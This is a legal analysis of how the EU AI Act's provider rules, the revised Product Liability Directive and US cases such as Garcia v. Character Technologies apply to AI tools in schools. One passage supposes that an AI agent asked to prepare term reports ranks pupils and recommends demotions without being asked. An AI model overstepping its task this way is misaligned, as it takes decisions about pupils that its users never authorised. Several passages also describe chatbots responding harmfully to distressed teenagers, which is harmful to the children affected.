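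From December 2027, a school that only uses a high-risk tool must follow the instructions, supervise the tool and keep its logs. A school that has become the AI Act provider must also do work that few schools have staff with the skills for. It must manage the system's risks, write its technical documentation, check that it complies with the Act and give it a CE mark, the label that EU law requires on products such as toys.

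The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an official copy that marks the July 2026 amendments, shows that lawmakers changed what the original provider and its suppliers must do after a trigger applies, but not the three triggers themselves.

### Putting a name on the system

A university that licenses software to watch students during online exams and rebrands it to match its website becomes the software's provider under the AI Act, even if the software works exactly as before. The same happens to a vendor that buys a marking engine from another company and sells it under its own brand. The rule makes sense because students and authorities will look to the name on the product when something goes wrong.

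Rebranding is the only case in which Article 25 leaves room for a contract to reassign the provider's duties. A university can keep its branding on the software and agree that the maker will carry out those duties. If the maker neglects them, a national authority might still pursue the university, because it is unclear whether such a contract changes who the provider is or only who does the work. It is also unclear whether a school crest on the login page counts as rebranding if the maker's name stays beside it. A school can avoid both problems by leaving the maker's branding unchanged.

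### Changing a high-risk system

A substantial modification is a change that the system's original assessment did not cover and that affects its compliance or purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys software to rank job applicants, then feeds it performance reviews and attendance records to pick staff for promotion as well. A school would do something similar if it bought a tool to place new pupils in maths groups, added their behaviour records and used it to decide who should repeat a year. The vendor would not have tested the tool for that decision, so the school would become its provider under the AI Act.

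Smaller changes are harder to classify. Schnurr's retailer might extend the software to more kinds of job, retrain it on recent applications or lower the cut-off score in the vendor's settings. Each change could alter the system's risks, even if the code stays the same. A school that moves a cut-off score within the range the vendor allows probably doesn't become the provider, because the vendor should foresee that people will use the settings it supplies. By the same reasoning, a school that switches off teacher approval wouldn't become the provider if the vendor had offered that option, though it would probably breach its own duty to supervise the tool.

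The vendor has some control over which later changes make a school the provider, because it writes the assessment against which an authority would judge those changes. If a vendor assesses its marking tool only for English essays by 15- and 16-year-olds, it has less testing to do, but a school that uses the tool for history essays may have gone beyond the assessment. Schnurr calls the breadth of the assessment a strategic choice, since it determines who has to pay for a new one. Schools should read the assessed scope as well as the list of features before they sign.

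### Using a chatbot for final grades

An organisation can change a system's purpose without altering the software. The chatbot that the girl uses to practise fractions isn't high-risk, because it only helps her learn. If her school began using the chatbot's record of her answers to set her final mark, the chatbot would be evaluating learning outcomes, which is a high-risk use, and the school would become its provider under the AI Act.

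A district could become the provider of a general chatbot by telling teachers to paste final essays into it with a standard prompt and record the mark it returns. If the chatbot wasn't already high-risk, the district has deliberately given it a high-risk purpose. Schnurr reaches the same conclusion about a company that uses a general chatbot to rank CVs.

A teacher who marks essays with a chatbot on her own initiative is a more difficult case. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and a teacher who does this against school rules looks more like someone misusing the product than someone giving it a new purpose. She is also acting for the school, so the school is the more likely provider if anyone is. A school that has banned the practice and doesn't know it is happening has a good argument that it didn't change the system's purpose, but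 that argument is weaker if the head of department knows that everyone does it.

Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into AI Act providers, and gives the example of a university whose lecturers use a chatbot to write exam questions and model answers, then mark the scripts by hand. Schnurr considers it uncertain whether the university becomes a provider. It probably stays a deployer, because the chatbot never evaluates a student, although a wrong model answer could lower a whole class's marks.

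AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, make this even harder. If a school asks an agent to prepare end-of-term reports, the agent might, without being asked, rank the pupils and recommend who should move to a lower group. Schnurr argues that the change-of-purpose rule doesn't suit such systems because it is based on the assumption that somebody chose the purpose. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a school's best protection is to limit which records the agent can open.

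### How the maker's marketing affects the school's role

The change-of-purpose rule applies only to a system that wasn't already high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general chatbot may already be high-risk if its maker promotes it for almost any task. If so, the maker would be the AI Act provider, and a district that graded with the chatbot would only be a deployer, because grading would already be one of its purposes. The table applies the draft guidelines to a district that sets final grades with each of three kinds of product.

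| How the maker presents the product | AI Act provider | What the maker owes the district |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot for almost any task, or one advertised for grading | The maker | All the duties of an AI Act provider |
| A tool for a narrower purpose, such as homework feedback, with no mention of high-risk use | The district | Documentation, known failures and technical access |
| A product whose maker clearly and consistently rules out high-risk use | The district | No cooperation under Article 25(2) |

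The district therefore has fewer duties if the maker was careless about its marketing. This is defensible, because a district that ignored a clear warning deserves more responsibility than one that believed an advertisement. But the district has to work out which case applies, and that may depend on sales material it never saw.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks the draft may make it hard for makers to exclude high-risk uses, because many advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public sector decisions.

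### What the original provider still owes

When a school or vendor becomes the AI Act provider of a system, the original provider loses that role for that system but keeps it for the copies that other customers use in the ordinary way. The original provider must cooperate closely with the new one and give it the information, technical access and other help it reasonably needs to comply.

Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must, where relevant, give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. A district that grades with a homework feedback tool could receive the vendor's test results, a warning that the tool undervalues essays by pupils still learning the language, and a test account for running several hundred old essays.

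A district would struggle to comply even with this help, and could hardly do so without it. Teichmann (2026) argues in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The change-of-purpose rule fits the control test, since the district alone decided to grade with the tool, but it fits the capability test badly because the district knows less than the vendor or the model provider about how the tool works.

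The biggest practical weakness is that nobody may notice when a school or vendor becomes the provider. Schnurr finds no duty on the new provider to tell the original one, and a company that serves thousands of customers through an API can't monitor how each uses its system. A district that doesn't realise it has become the provider won't ask the company for help, and the company won't know to offer any.

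The change may also bring in a different regulator. The AI Office supervises Google's own chatbot. If a district turned that chatbot into a grading system, the national authority would presumably supervise the grading system, because the district is outside Google's corporate group.

### Ruling out high-risk use

The original provider owes no cooperation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception matters mainly when someone changes a system's purpose. It can hardly help the maker of an exam-monitoring system that a university rebrands, because that system was already high-risk.

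Taken alone, OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies probably don't clearly rule out high-risk uses, because both allow their models to be used for serious decisions about students under conditions such as human review. Google's age limit for the Gemini API doesn't rule them out either, since a university could still use the API to mark adult students' final exams. Any of these companies may have a stricter exclusion in another document.

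A chatbot's maker that sets conditions on high-risk uses, instead of banning them, could make its own chatbot high-risk. On a strict reading of the European Commission's draft, this might apply to ChatGPT and Claude, because their makers don't consistently exclude such uses. The companies therefore have a strong reason to ban all such uses in Europe before December 2027. A school that ignored the ban would then become the provider, with no right to the maker's help under Article 25(2).

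The duty to cooperate therefore matters little for general chatbots. If the maker's exclusion is clear and consistent, the maker owes no cooperation, and if it isn't, the maker is probably already the AI Act provider. The duty should be more useful for narrower tools, whose vendors often describe what a product is for without listing what it must not be turned into.

Schnurr notes that the Act doesn't specify where an exclusion must appear or whether the maker must back it with technical safeguards. A chatbot that refuses to mark final exams would be much stronger evidence of an exclusion than a sentence deep in the terms.

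### Whether the exception also cancels the release

The exception has a drafting problem because it begins "This paragraph shall not apply", and the paragraph contains both the original provider's release from its role and its duty to cooperate. Read literally, the exception would leave a maker that forbade high-risk use as an AI Act provider alongside the district, even though a maker that set no such restriction would be released.

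The literal reading is probably wrong. The same sentence describes the result only as freedom from the duty to cooperate and hand over documentation. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret it) also links an express exclusion only to cooperation. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026, *Regulating AI Agents*) and Schnurr both read the exception as cancelling only the cooperation duties. It would also be odd for lawmakers to penalise the more cautious company, as the literal reading would.

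Even if a court adopted the literal reading, the district might gain little. A system's risk category depends largely on the purpose its provider specified, and the maker could argue that the purpose it specified excluded grading. If that argument succeeded, the maker would remain the provider of an ordinary chatbot, with few duties, and the district would still have the remaining duties.

### Agreements with suppliers

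Many vendors are AI Act providers simply because they built a high-risk product, without meeting any of the three triggers. A vendor that builds a marking tool on another company's model needs information that only the model provider has. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give, so that the vendor can comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the supplies this covers. A school that has become the AI Act provider is entitled to the same agreement with its own suppliers.

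Standard terms that a vendor accepts with a click may count as a written agreement, but they satisfy Article 25(4) only if they specify the help the vendor needs. A contract that offers the model "as is" and disclaims accuracy gives little help to a vendor that must tell schools how accurate its tool is.

Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk use. A model provider could therefore have no duty to cooperate with a district that repurposed its chatbot, but still have to help a vendor that built the model into a marking tool. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes closing this gap in the suppliers' favour. Suppliers could opt out with a clear statement, unless they had a contract concerning the high-risk system and had known about and accepted that use. Suppliers without such a contract would have no duty to help.

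Schnurr wrote both papers for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, with support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. CERRE states that these companies bear no responsibility for the contents, but Microsoft supplies AI systems to other businesses and would benefit from narrow supplier duties. The proposal addresses a real problem, since a web search provider shouldn't have to document its service for every marking tool that uses it. But lawmakers wrote an opt-out into one part of Article 25 and not the other, and a court may well assume the difference was deliberate.

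The duty doesn't apply to tools, services, processes or components that someone releases to the public under a free and open-source licence. A volunteer whose open-source spell-checker ends up inside a marking tool has no such duty to the vendor. The exemption excludes general-purpose AI models, so a company that releases one openly still has the duty. But a vendor can download such a model without ever contacting its maker, so it is hard to see how the agreement would come about.

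### What model providers owe every vendor

The vendor of an ordinary tutoring chatbot can rely on Article 53, which since August 2025 has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to any firm that intends to build the model into its own system. Article 25(4) doesn't apply to the vendor because its product isn't high-risk.

The documentation must help the firm comply with its own duties under the Act and understand what the model can and can't do. It covers the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it suits, the usage policy, the technical requirements, and the type and origin of the training data. A school that builds its own tutor on a model should also be entitled to this documentation, but a school that only buys a finished product is not.

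The list is general and doesn't require the model provider to report how the model responds to a distressed thirteen-year-old. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to answer vendors' reasonable requests for further information, normally within 14 days. The vendor of the fractions chatbot could use this commitment to ask what tests the provider has run on conversations about self-harm. Providers of open-source models don't owe vendors the listed documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk.

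A vendor that fine-tunes a model on its own marked essays might worry about becoming a model provider. Teichmann regards the threshold for this as a grey area that needs more guidance, but in July 2025 the Commission set a rough one at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. That is far more than an ordinary edtech vendor would use.

### Long chains, trade secrets and frequent updates

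These duties work best when the vendor deals directly with the model provider, but often it doesn't. A vendor may reach a model through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud service, or through a broker, as Khan Academy does. A district that grades with Microsoft's Copilot has a contract with Microsoft, although part of the product may run on OpenAI's models. Neither the vendor nor the district can sign an agreement with a company it has no dealings with, and the model provider may not know that its model is marking exams.

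Schnurr recommends passing requests along the chain of existing contracts, so the district would ask Microsoft and Microsoft would ask OpenAI. This is more realistic than expecting a district to track down every supplier, but Article 25(4) covers only the agreement between the AI Act provider and its suppliers. Whether OpenAI had to answer Microsoft would depend on the contract between them, and if that contract were weak, the district might get no answer.

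Trade secrets limit what suppliers will disclose. A vendor needs to know how the model performs for different groups of pupils, but the model provider may consider that information commercially sensitive. Article 25 expressly protects trade secrets when an original provider cooperates with a new one, and a recital extends similar protection to suppliers. Schnurr suggests that suppliers publish general information, share sensitive details under confidentiality agreements and send the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party. A regulator could then check the model provider's safety testing without the vendor seeing it. But Article 25(4) makes the supplier answerable to the vendor, so disclosing to a regulator instead would need further guidance.

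Suppliers also worry about receiving too many vague questions. Schnurr would limit the duty to share information to requests that relate to a specific obligation, and sees a stronger case for sharing more when the supplied component or service has more influence on the system's risks. By that test, the vendor of an AI marking tool could ask its model provider for a lot of information, because the model does most of the marking.

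Frequent updates can make the answers obsolete. Replacing the model inside a marking tool may also count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. Schnurr warns against treating every update that way, because vendors might then stop improving their products. He suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a large one.

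An update to one product can also cause problems in another. In one of Schnurr's examples, a recalibrated risk score at a hospital disrupts the alarms in another company's software. A school could face the same problem if a reading test fed its scores into a separate placement tool. A routine update to the test might put pupils in the wrong groups even if the placement tool had not changed, and both vendors might miss the error.

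A vendor that uses a model through an API may also lack records of what happened, because it usually can't see the model provider's logs. If it wants evidence when a grade is disputed, it has to keep its own logs.

### The guidance that hasn't arrived

In its May 2026 draft, the European Commission said it would publish separate guidelines on Article 25 with more detail on the three triggers. Its list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, also includes a document on substantial modification. The Commission had apparently published neither by early December 2026.

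The AI Office may also recommend voluntary terms for contracts between AI Act providers and their suppliers, but it doesn't appear to have done so yet. The Commission's model clauses for public buyers cover the contract between the school and the vendor instead. Schnurr reports that firms are already asking their suppliers what help they will get with the high-risk rules.

In the meantime, a school can write some protection into its contract with the vendor. The vendor can promise to state the product's assessed scope in plain language, warn the school before a setting or new use would go beyond that scope, and supply the documentation if the school becomes the AI Act provider anyway. The vendor needs matching promises from its model provider, or it may be unable to supply that documentation.

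## Product liability claims against the model provider and the vendor

A vendor that breaks the EU AI Act may be fined, but none of that money goes to the student its product harmed, who has to claim compensation under another law. In the EU, the most promising one is the new Product Liability Directive, which starts to apply on 9 December 2026. American students have to rely on older product liability and negligence law, which courts are still adapting to chatbots.

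Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The injured person needs no contract with the manufacturer, which helps the girl practising fractions because her school signed all the contracts.

### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's 1985 directive on product liability covered movable goods, and lawyers argued for years about whether that included apps. Its replacement, the revised Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), lists software as a product. One of its recitals treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer (DataGuidance, *EU*, 2024). A company also counts as the manufacturer if it puts its own name on a product that another company made. A vendor therefore can't avoid liability by showing that the model provider did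 the difficult part.

The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (A May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December.) Older products, probably including the chatbot the girl already uses, stay under the old rules. Law firm Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) suggests that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. It is unclear how big the update must be, but replacing the model inside a tutor might well count, as it might under the AI Act.

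Under the directive, a student has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Her claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The directive doesn't apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 governs product liability. It is unclear whether that Act covers software supplied online.

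### Which school harms count

The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of private data. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so a student claiming psychological harm needs a diagnosis and can't claim for distress alone.

| Harm | Could the student claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Bad reply to a student in distress, or a missed alert | Yes, for a physical injury or a diagnosed illness |
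| False finding of cheating | Only if it makes her ill; a lost degree or lost earnings alone don't count |
| Biased grading or placement | Only if it makes her ill, and she would struggle to show that a wrong mark is a safety defect |
| False alarm from a safety filter | Possibly, if staff or police injure her or she develops a diagnosed condition |
| Leak or misuse of data | Not for the leak itself, which data protection law covers |

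A student with a qualifying injury can recover all the resulting financial losses, such as the cost of therapy. National law determines whether she also gets money for pain and suffering. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French news site ActuIA, similarly states that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses.

The Product Liability Directive and the AI Act overlap very little in schools. Faults in tools the Act classes as high-risk mostly deprive students of marks, places and opportunities, which the directive doesn't compensate. A student who loses a university place to faulty software may therefore get help from a regulator but have no product claim. A tutoring chatbot can contribute to a death, which the directive does cover, but it usually isn't high-risk, so an injured student may have a claim and little help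 from the regulator.

### Whether a harmful reply is a product defect

A vendor's best legal argument may be that the girl's complaint is about information. The directive's recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about an Austrian newspaper that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

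A chatbot's reply differs from a newspaper column because software produced it, and the directive expressly covers software. A claim would be strongest if it concerned what the product did or failed to do, for example if it missed a plain sign of distress, alerted nobody and continued the lesson. A claim over one badly worded sentence looks more like the horseradish case. Courts in different countries could draw this line differently until the Court of Justice rules on it.

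### What she would have to prove

The student must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered an injury and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's foreseeable uses and the specific needs of its intended users. A maths chatbot sold to schools for thirteen-year-olds therefore has to be safe for them even when they write about something other than maths.

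If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, the court must also take into account any failure to do so. For software that screens messages for signs of self-harm, a missed message is therefore evidence of a defect. No filter catches everything, so one miss shouldn't be enough to prove a defect. But a vendor that sells screening takes on a legal risk that a vendor without it can partly avoid, and the law shouldn't push vendors to drop the feature. A court can prevent this by holding that families are entitled to expect some screening in any chatbot that children use alone.

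The companies hold most of the evidence, but once the student has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose what is relevant. She would want the chat logs, the vendor's hidden instructions, the alert threshold, the model version and any tests on conversations about self-harm. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present the material in an understandable form.

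If a defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. Under zero data retention, however, the model provider has no conversation logs to disclose, so the vendor's own logs become the main evidence.

The court must also presume a defect in two other situations:

- The student shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use. A chatbot that encouraged a child to hurt herself would be a good candidate.
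- The student shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. This helps less than it might, because few such rules apply to an ordinary tutor.

Once the student has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely. The companies can try to rebut all of these presumptions. A vendor would probably point to an illness that began before the student first used the chatbot, so her medical records could matter as much as the software's records.

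### The vendor and the model provider under the directive

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A component can be intangible, and it can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A model that a vendor accesses through an API fits that description.

| What the student must show | Against the vendor | Against the model provider |
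|---|---|---|
| Role | It developed the tutor or sold it under its own name | It supplied a model that the vendor built into the tutor |
| Defect | The tutor as a whole was unsafe | The model itself was defective and made the tutor defective |
| Injury and cause | The tutor's defect caused a recognised injury | The model's defect caused the same injury |
| The defendant's likely answer | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time | The vendor's design or instructions caused the defect |

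A student has an easier claim against the vendor than against the model provider. The vendor is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own work, so she needs to find out which company caused the harmful reply only if she also wants to hold the model provider liable.

If the vendor's hidden instructions told the chatbot to steer every conversation back to maths, the model provider would have a good defence, because the directive excuses a component maker when the defect comes from the design of the finished product. If the instructions told the chatbot to suggest a helpline and it didn't, the defect looks more likely to be in the model. An expert could send the girl's message to the model with and without the vendor's instructions and compare the answers, as long as the provider hasn't retired that version.

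A vendor will find it harder than an ordinary manufacturer to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. Companies keep control of online software after they sell it, so the court looks at what science could have revealed throughout that period. The industry already knows that a chatbot may respond badly to a suicidal teenager. A vendor also cannot claim that the defect arose after the sale if it came from an update under the vendor's control or from a failure to supply a safety update.

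A contract can't limit what a company owes the injured person, so the twelve-month liability caps and "as is" clauses in the model providers' terms don't affect the student's claim. Google could still cite its ban on using its API in products for under-18s to argue that the model wasn't meant for children. That argument would be harder for OpenAI and Anthropic, which allow products for minors under certain conditions.

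The companies are jointly and severally liable, meaning that the student can collect the whole sum from either one. A third party's mistake doesn't reduce what they owe her, even if a teacher ignored the alert or her parents let her use the chatbot alone at night. The court can reduce the award for her own fault, for example if she deliberately worked around a safeguard, so the companies could still make an argument like OpenAI's in the Raine case.

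A company that has paid damages can then pursue the others, and the contracts matter again. If the vendor has agreed to indemnify the model provider, it may end up bearing the whole loss. The vendor might challenge the indemnity on the ground that the directive specifically allows a manufacturer to waive its claims against a supplier of defective software when the supplier is a small firm. That might imply that a waiver that benefits a large supplier is invalid. The argument is untested, and the directive otherwise leaves these claims to national law.

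If the maker of a product or component is based outside the EU, for example in the United States, the student can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU as well as the maker itself.

### Why a school that only uses the tool falls outside

The directive applies to manufacturers and suppliers, and a school doesn't become either by using a product. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian practitioner's guide, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. The adviser doesn't become a manufacturer but remains liable for mistakes in the letters under the ordinary rules. Likewise, a student can still sue a school for negligence or under data protection law.

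A school moves closer to the manufacturer's role in some of the same ways that could make it an AI Act provider:

- **Rebranding.** A school that puts its own name on a vendor's chatbot, and so presents itself as the maker, counts as the manufacturer.
- **Building.** A manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.
- **Modifying.** Whoever substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on the manufacturer's liability. It can escape if the defect lay in a part it didn't change.

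Each of these leads to liability only if the product reaches the market or goes into service "in the course of a commercial activity". A private school that charges fees might meet that test, but a state school that builds a free AI tutor for its own pupils has a good argument that it doesn't. A school that changes a chatbot's purpose without altering the chatbot itself may be a provider under the AI Act without being a manufacturer, because it is doubtful whether a new use counts as modifying the product.

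A private school might also count as a distributor if it passes software on to families. Distributors are liable only when the student can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. Keeping a record of the vendor's European entity should be enough to avoid this liability.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes strict liability for organisations that deploy AI agents as an open legal question. Holding schools strictly liable for a chatbot they can neither inspect nor retrain would be hard to justify.

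### Countries that have missed the deadline

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the Product Liability Directive. With less than four months left, three had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

| Progress when Reed Smith counted | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft law ready | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
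| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since completed its reform, which parliament passed on 8 October. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls it the first comprehensive revision of the country's product liability law since 1989. Austria published a draft, but the consultation closed only on 12 November, and Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament five days before the transposition deadline.

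A student can be worse off if her country is late in writing the directive into national law. A directive doesn't by itself create duties for private companies, so a student in Spain couldn't simply rely on its text against a vendor. Spanish judges would have to interpret existing law to match the directive as far as they could. If that failed, she might be able to sue the state for the delay, but that would be a slow way to get money for therapy.

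The national laws should be nearly identical, because the directive doesn't let countries set stricter or looser rules except where it says so. But Finland won't let companies argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany generally will. Finland and Sweden have also proposed easier conditions for the presumptions that help claimants, though Reed Smith doubts the directive allows this.

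### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who had to prove fault under national law. Courts could have ordered companies and users to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the software's output. A student suing over a biased placement tool could have used the directive against the school as well as the vendor. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

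The decision is still contested. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law in a European Parliament debate in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the critics' complaint is about compensation, which the AI Act doesn't address. The revised Product Liability Directive addresses it better, though it doesn't cover most of the harms that grading and placement tools cause. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, discusses this gap and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain.

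### Claims under American law

American product liability is mostly state law, and an injured student would normally bring several claims at once. A design defect claim alleges that the product's design was unreasonably dangerous. Depending on the state, the court asks whether the product was less safe than ordinary users would expect, or whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the company didn't disclose risks it should have disclosed. Both claims normally require the chatbot to count as a product. A negligence claim doesn't, but the student must prove that the company was careless.

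| Claim | Against the vendor | Against the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | A feature of the tutor, or the lack of one, made it unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury | The model itself was defective, or the provider substantially took part in building it into the tutor and the combination was defective |
| Failure to warn | The vendor didn't tell the school or family about a risk it should have known, and a warning would have changed what they did | The provider didn't adequately warn the vendor, or couldn't reasonably rely on it to pass the warning on |
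| Negligence | A careful vendor would have tested, filtered or alerted better | The provider trained, tested or released the model carelessly, and harm to students was foreseeable |

A failure-to-warn claim against a model provider is difficult to win. In 2016 California's Supreme Court held that a supplier of raw asbestos could meet its duty to warn the eventual users by relying on the company that bought it to pass on the warning. The supplier must have warned that company adequately, or the company must already have known the danger, and the reliance must have been reasonable. Anthropic requires vendors to warn their users that output may be wrong, but it would have more trouble showing that it reasonably relied on a two-person company it had never checked than on a large vendor.

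Causation is often the hardest element to prove in a self-harm case. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's negligence and the death, with exceptions, such as when the defendant had a special duty to protect the person. A claim would be stronger than most if the vendor's own filter had flagged the student's message, because the vendor would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

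Product liability claims rarely help with unfair decisions because courts generally don't award damages for purely financial loss under product liability. A student may instead be able to sue the vendor under discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a 2024 ruling cited by Blycha and colleagues, a federal court in California let a claim proceed that a company selling software to screen job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. A student might try the same argument against the maker of a placement tool, but it may not work because education discrimination laws mainly bind organisations that receive federal money.

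### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading American ruling on chatbots as products came from a case that did not involve a school. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. He used Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with Google, Alphabet and Character Technologies' two founders.

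According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character Technologies argued that product liability didn't apply because its chatbot was software and not a tangible good. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the product liability claim in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Her order treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks and reporting tools, but not to the extent that they concerned the ideas and expressions in the conversations.

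Claims for wrongful death and deceptive trade practices also survived, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Legal Newsline reported that Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and dismissed Alphabet from the case.

The ruling has limited authority. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and one trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. In January 2026, court filings showed that the defendants had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families who had filed similar suits in other states. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

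Her distinction between the app and its words would affect a school vendor and its model provider differently. A student's lawyer would point to missing features, such as an alert to an adult, a limit on evening use or a handover to a helpline, which are mostly the vendor's responsibility. The model provider mainly contributes the replies, which are closer to the "ideas or expressions" that the ruling excludes. The student's lawyers would answer that training a model to agree with its users is also a design choice. If courts reject that answer, the vendor will face most of the product claims, including some over the behaviour of a model it couldn't retrain.

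The ruling's critics doubt that the distinction works. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that designing an app is itself a form of expression. His objection has some force for a chatbot, where conversation is the product, but less for an alert that never reached a teacher, because nobody was trying to express an opinion through that failure.

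### Google as a supplier

Garcia's claim against Google matters most to model providers. Google didn't run the app, but the judge let Garcia argue that it was a "component part manufacturer". According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, gave the app's maker access to essential computing infrastructure, and substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

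Conway also allowed a claim that Google aided and abetted the harm. Character.AI's founders had worked on the model at Google, which decided in 2021 not to release it after employees warned that users might read too much into its words. Google later paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson said the companies were entirely separate and that Google did not create, design or manage any part of the app.

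Under the rule that many American courts follow, a component maker is liable only if the component is itself defective or the maker substantially participated in integrating it. A provider that sells the same API to thousands of vendors, and never sees their designs, hasn't obviously participated in integrating it into any of their products. Therefore, Goldman's fear that any company offering a model for others to build on could now be strictly liable for whatever went wrong seems too broad.

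The rule does discourage model providers from helping vendors with safety. Reviewing a vendor's safety prompts or helping to tune its filters increases the provider's participation, which a student's lawyer could use as evidence against it. Courts should be slow to accept such evidence where the provider helped only to make the product safer. Otherwise, a provider's safest legal course would be to sell access without asking about the product.

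### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies and Google also relied on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference, including court-awarded damages. They argued that users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway accepted that the companies could assert their users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. FIRE, a free speech group, calls her analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Goldman considers it plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. He also points to *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected, partly on free speech grounds, claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users.

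The critics are probably right that a chatbot's words are speech in some sense, but that wouldn't end a student's case, because many ordinary laws cover harmful conduct that people carry out with words. Goldman's strongest example, that courts can't require age checks online, has also weakened since he wrote, because in June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with sexual content, though it hasn't extended that ruling to chatbots. The argument that users freely chose to hear the chatbot applies poorly when a teacher assigned it.

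Later cases are testing similar defences. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms, which supports claims over features instead of content. OpenAI, which is defending a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, told the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. A vendor that screens students' messages could less easily claim that it didn't know about a danger, though a model provider that kept no messages might still make that claim.

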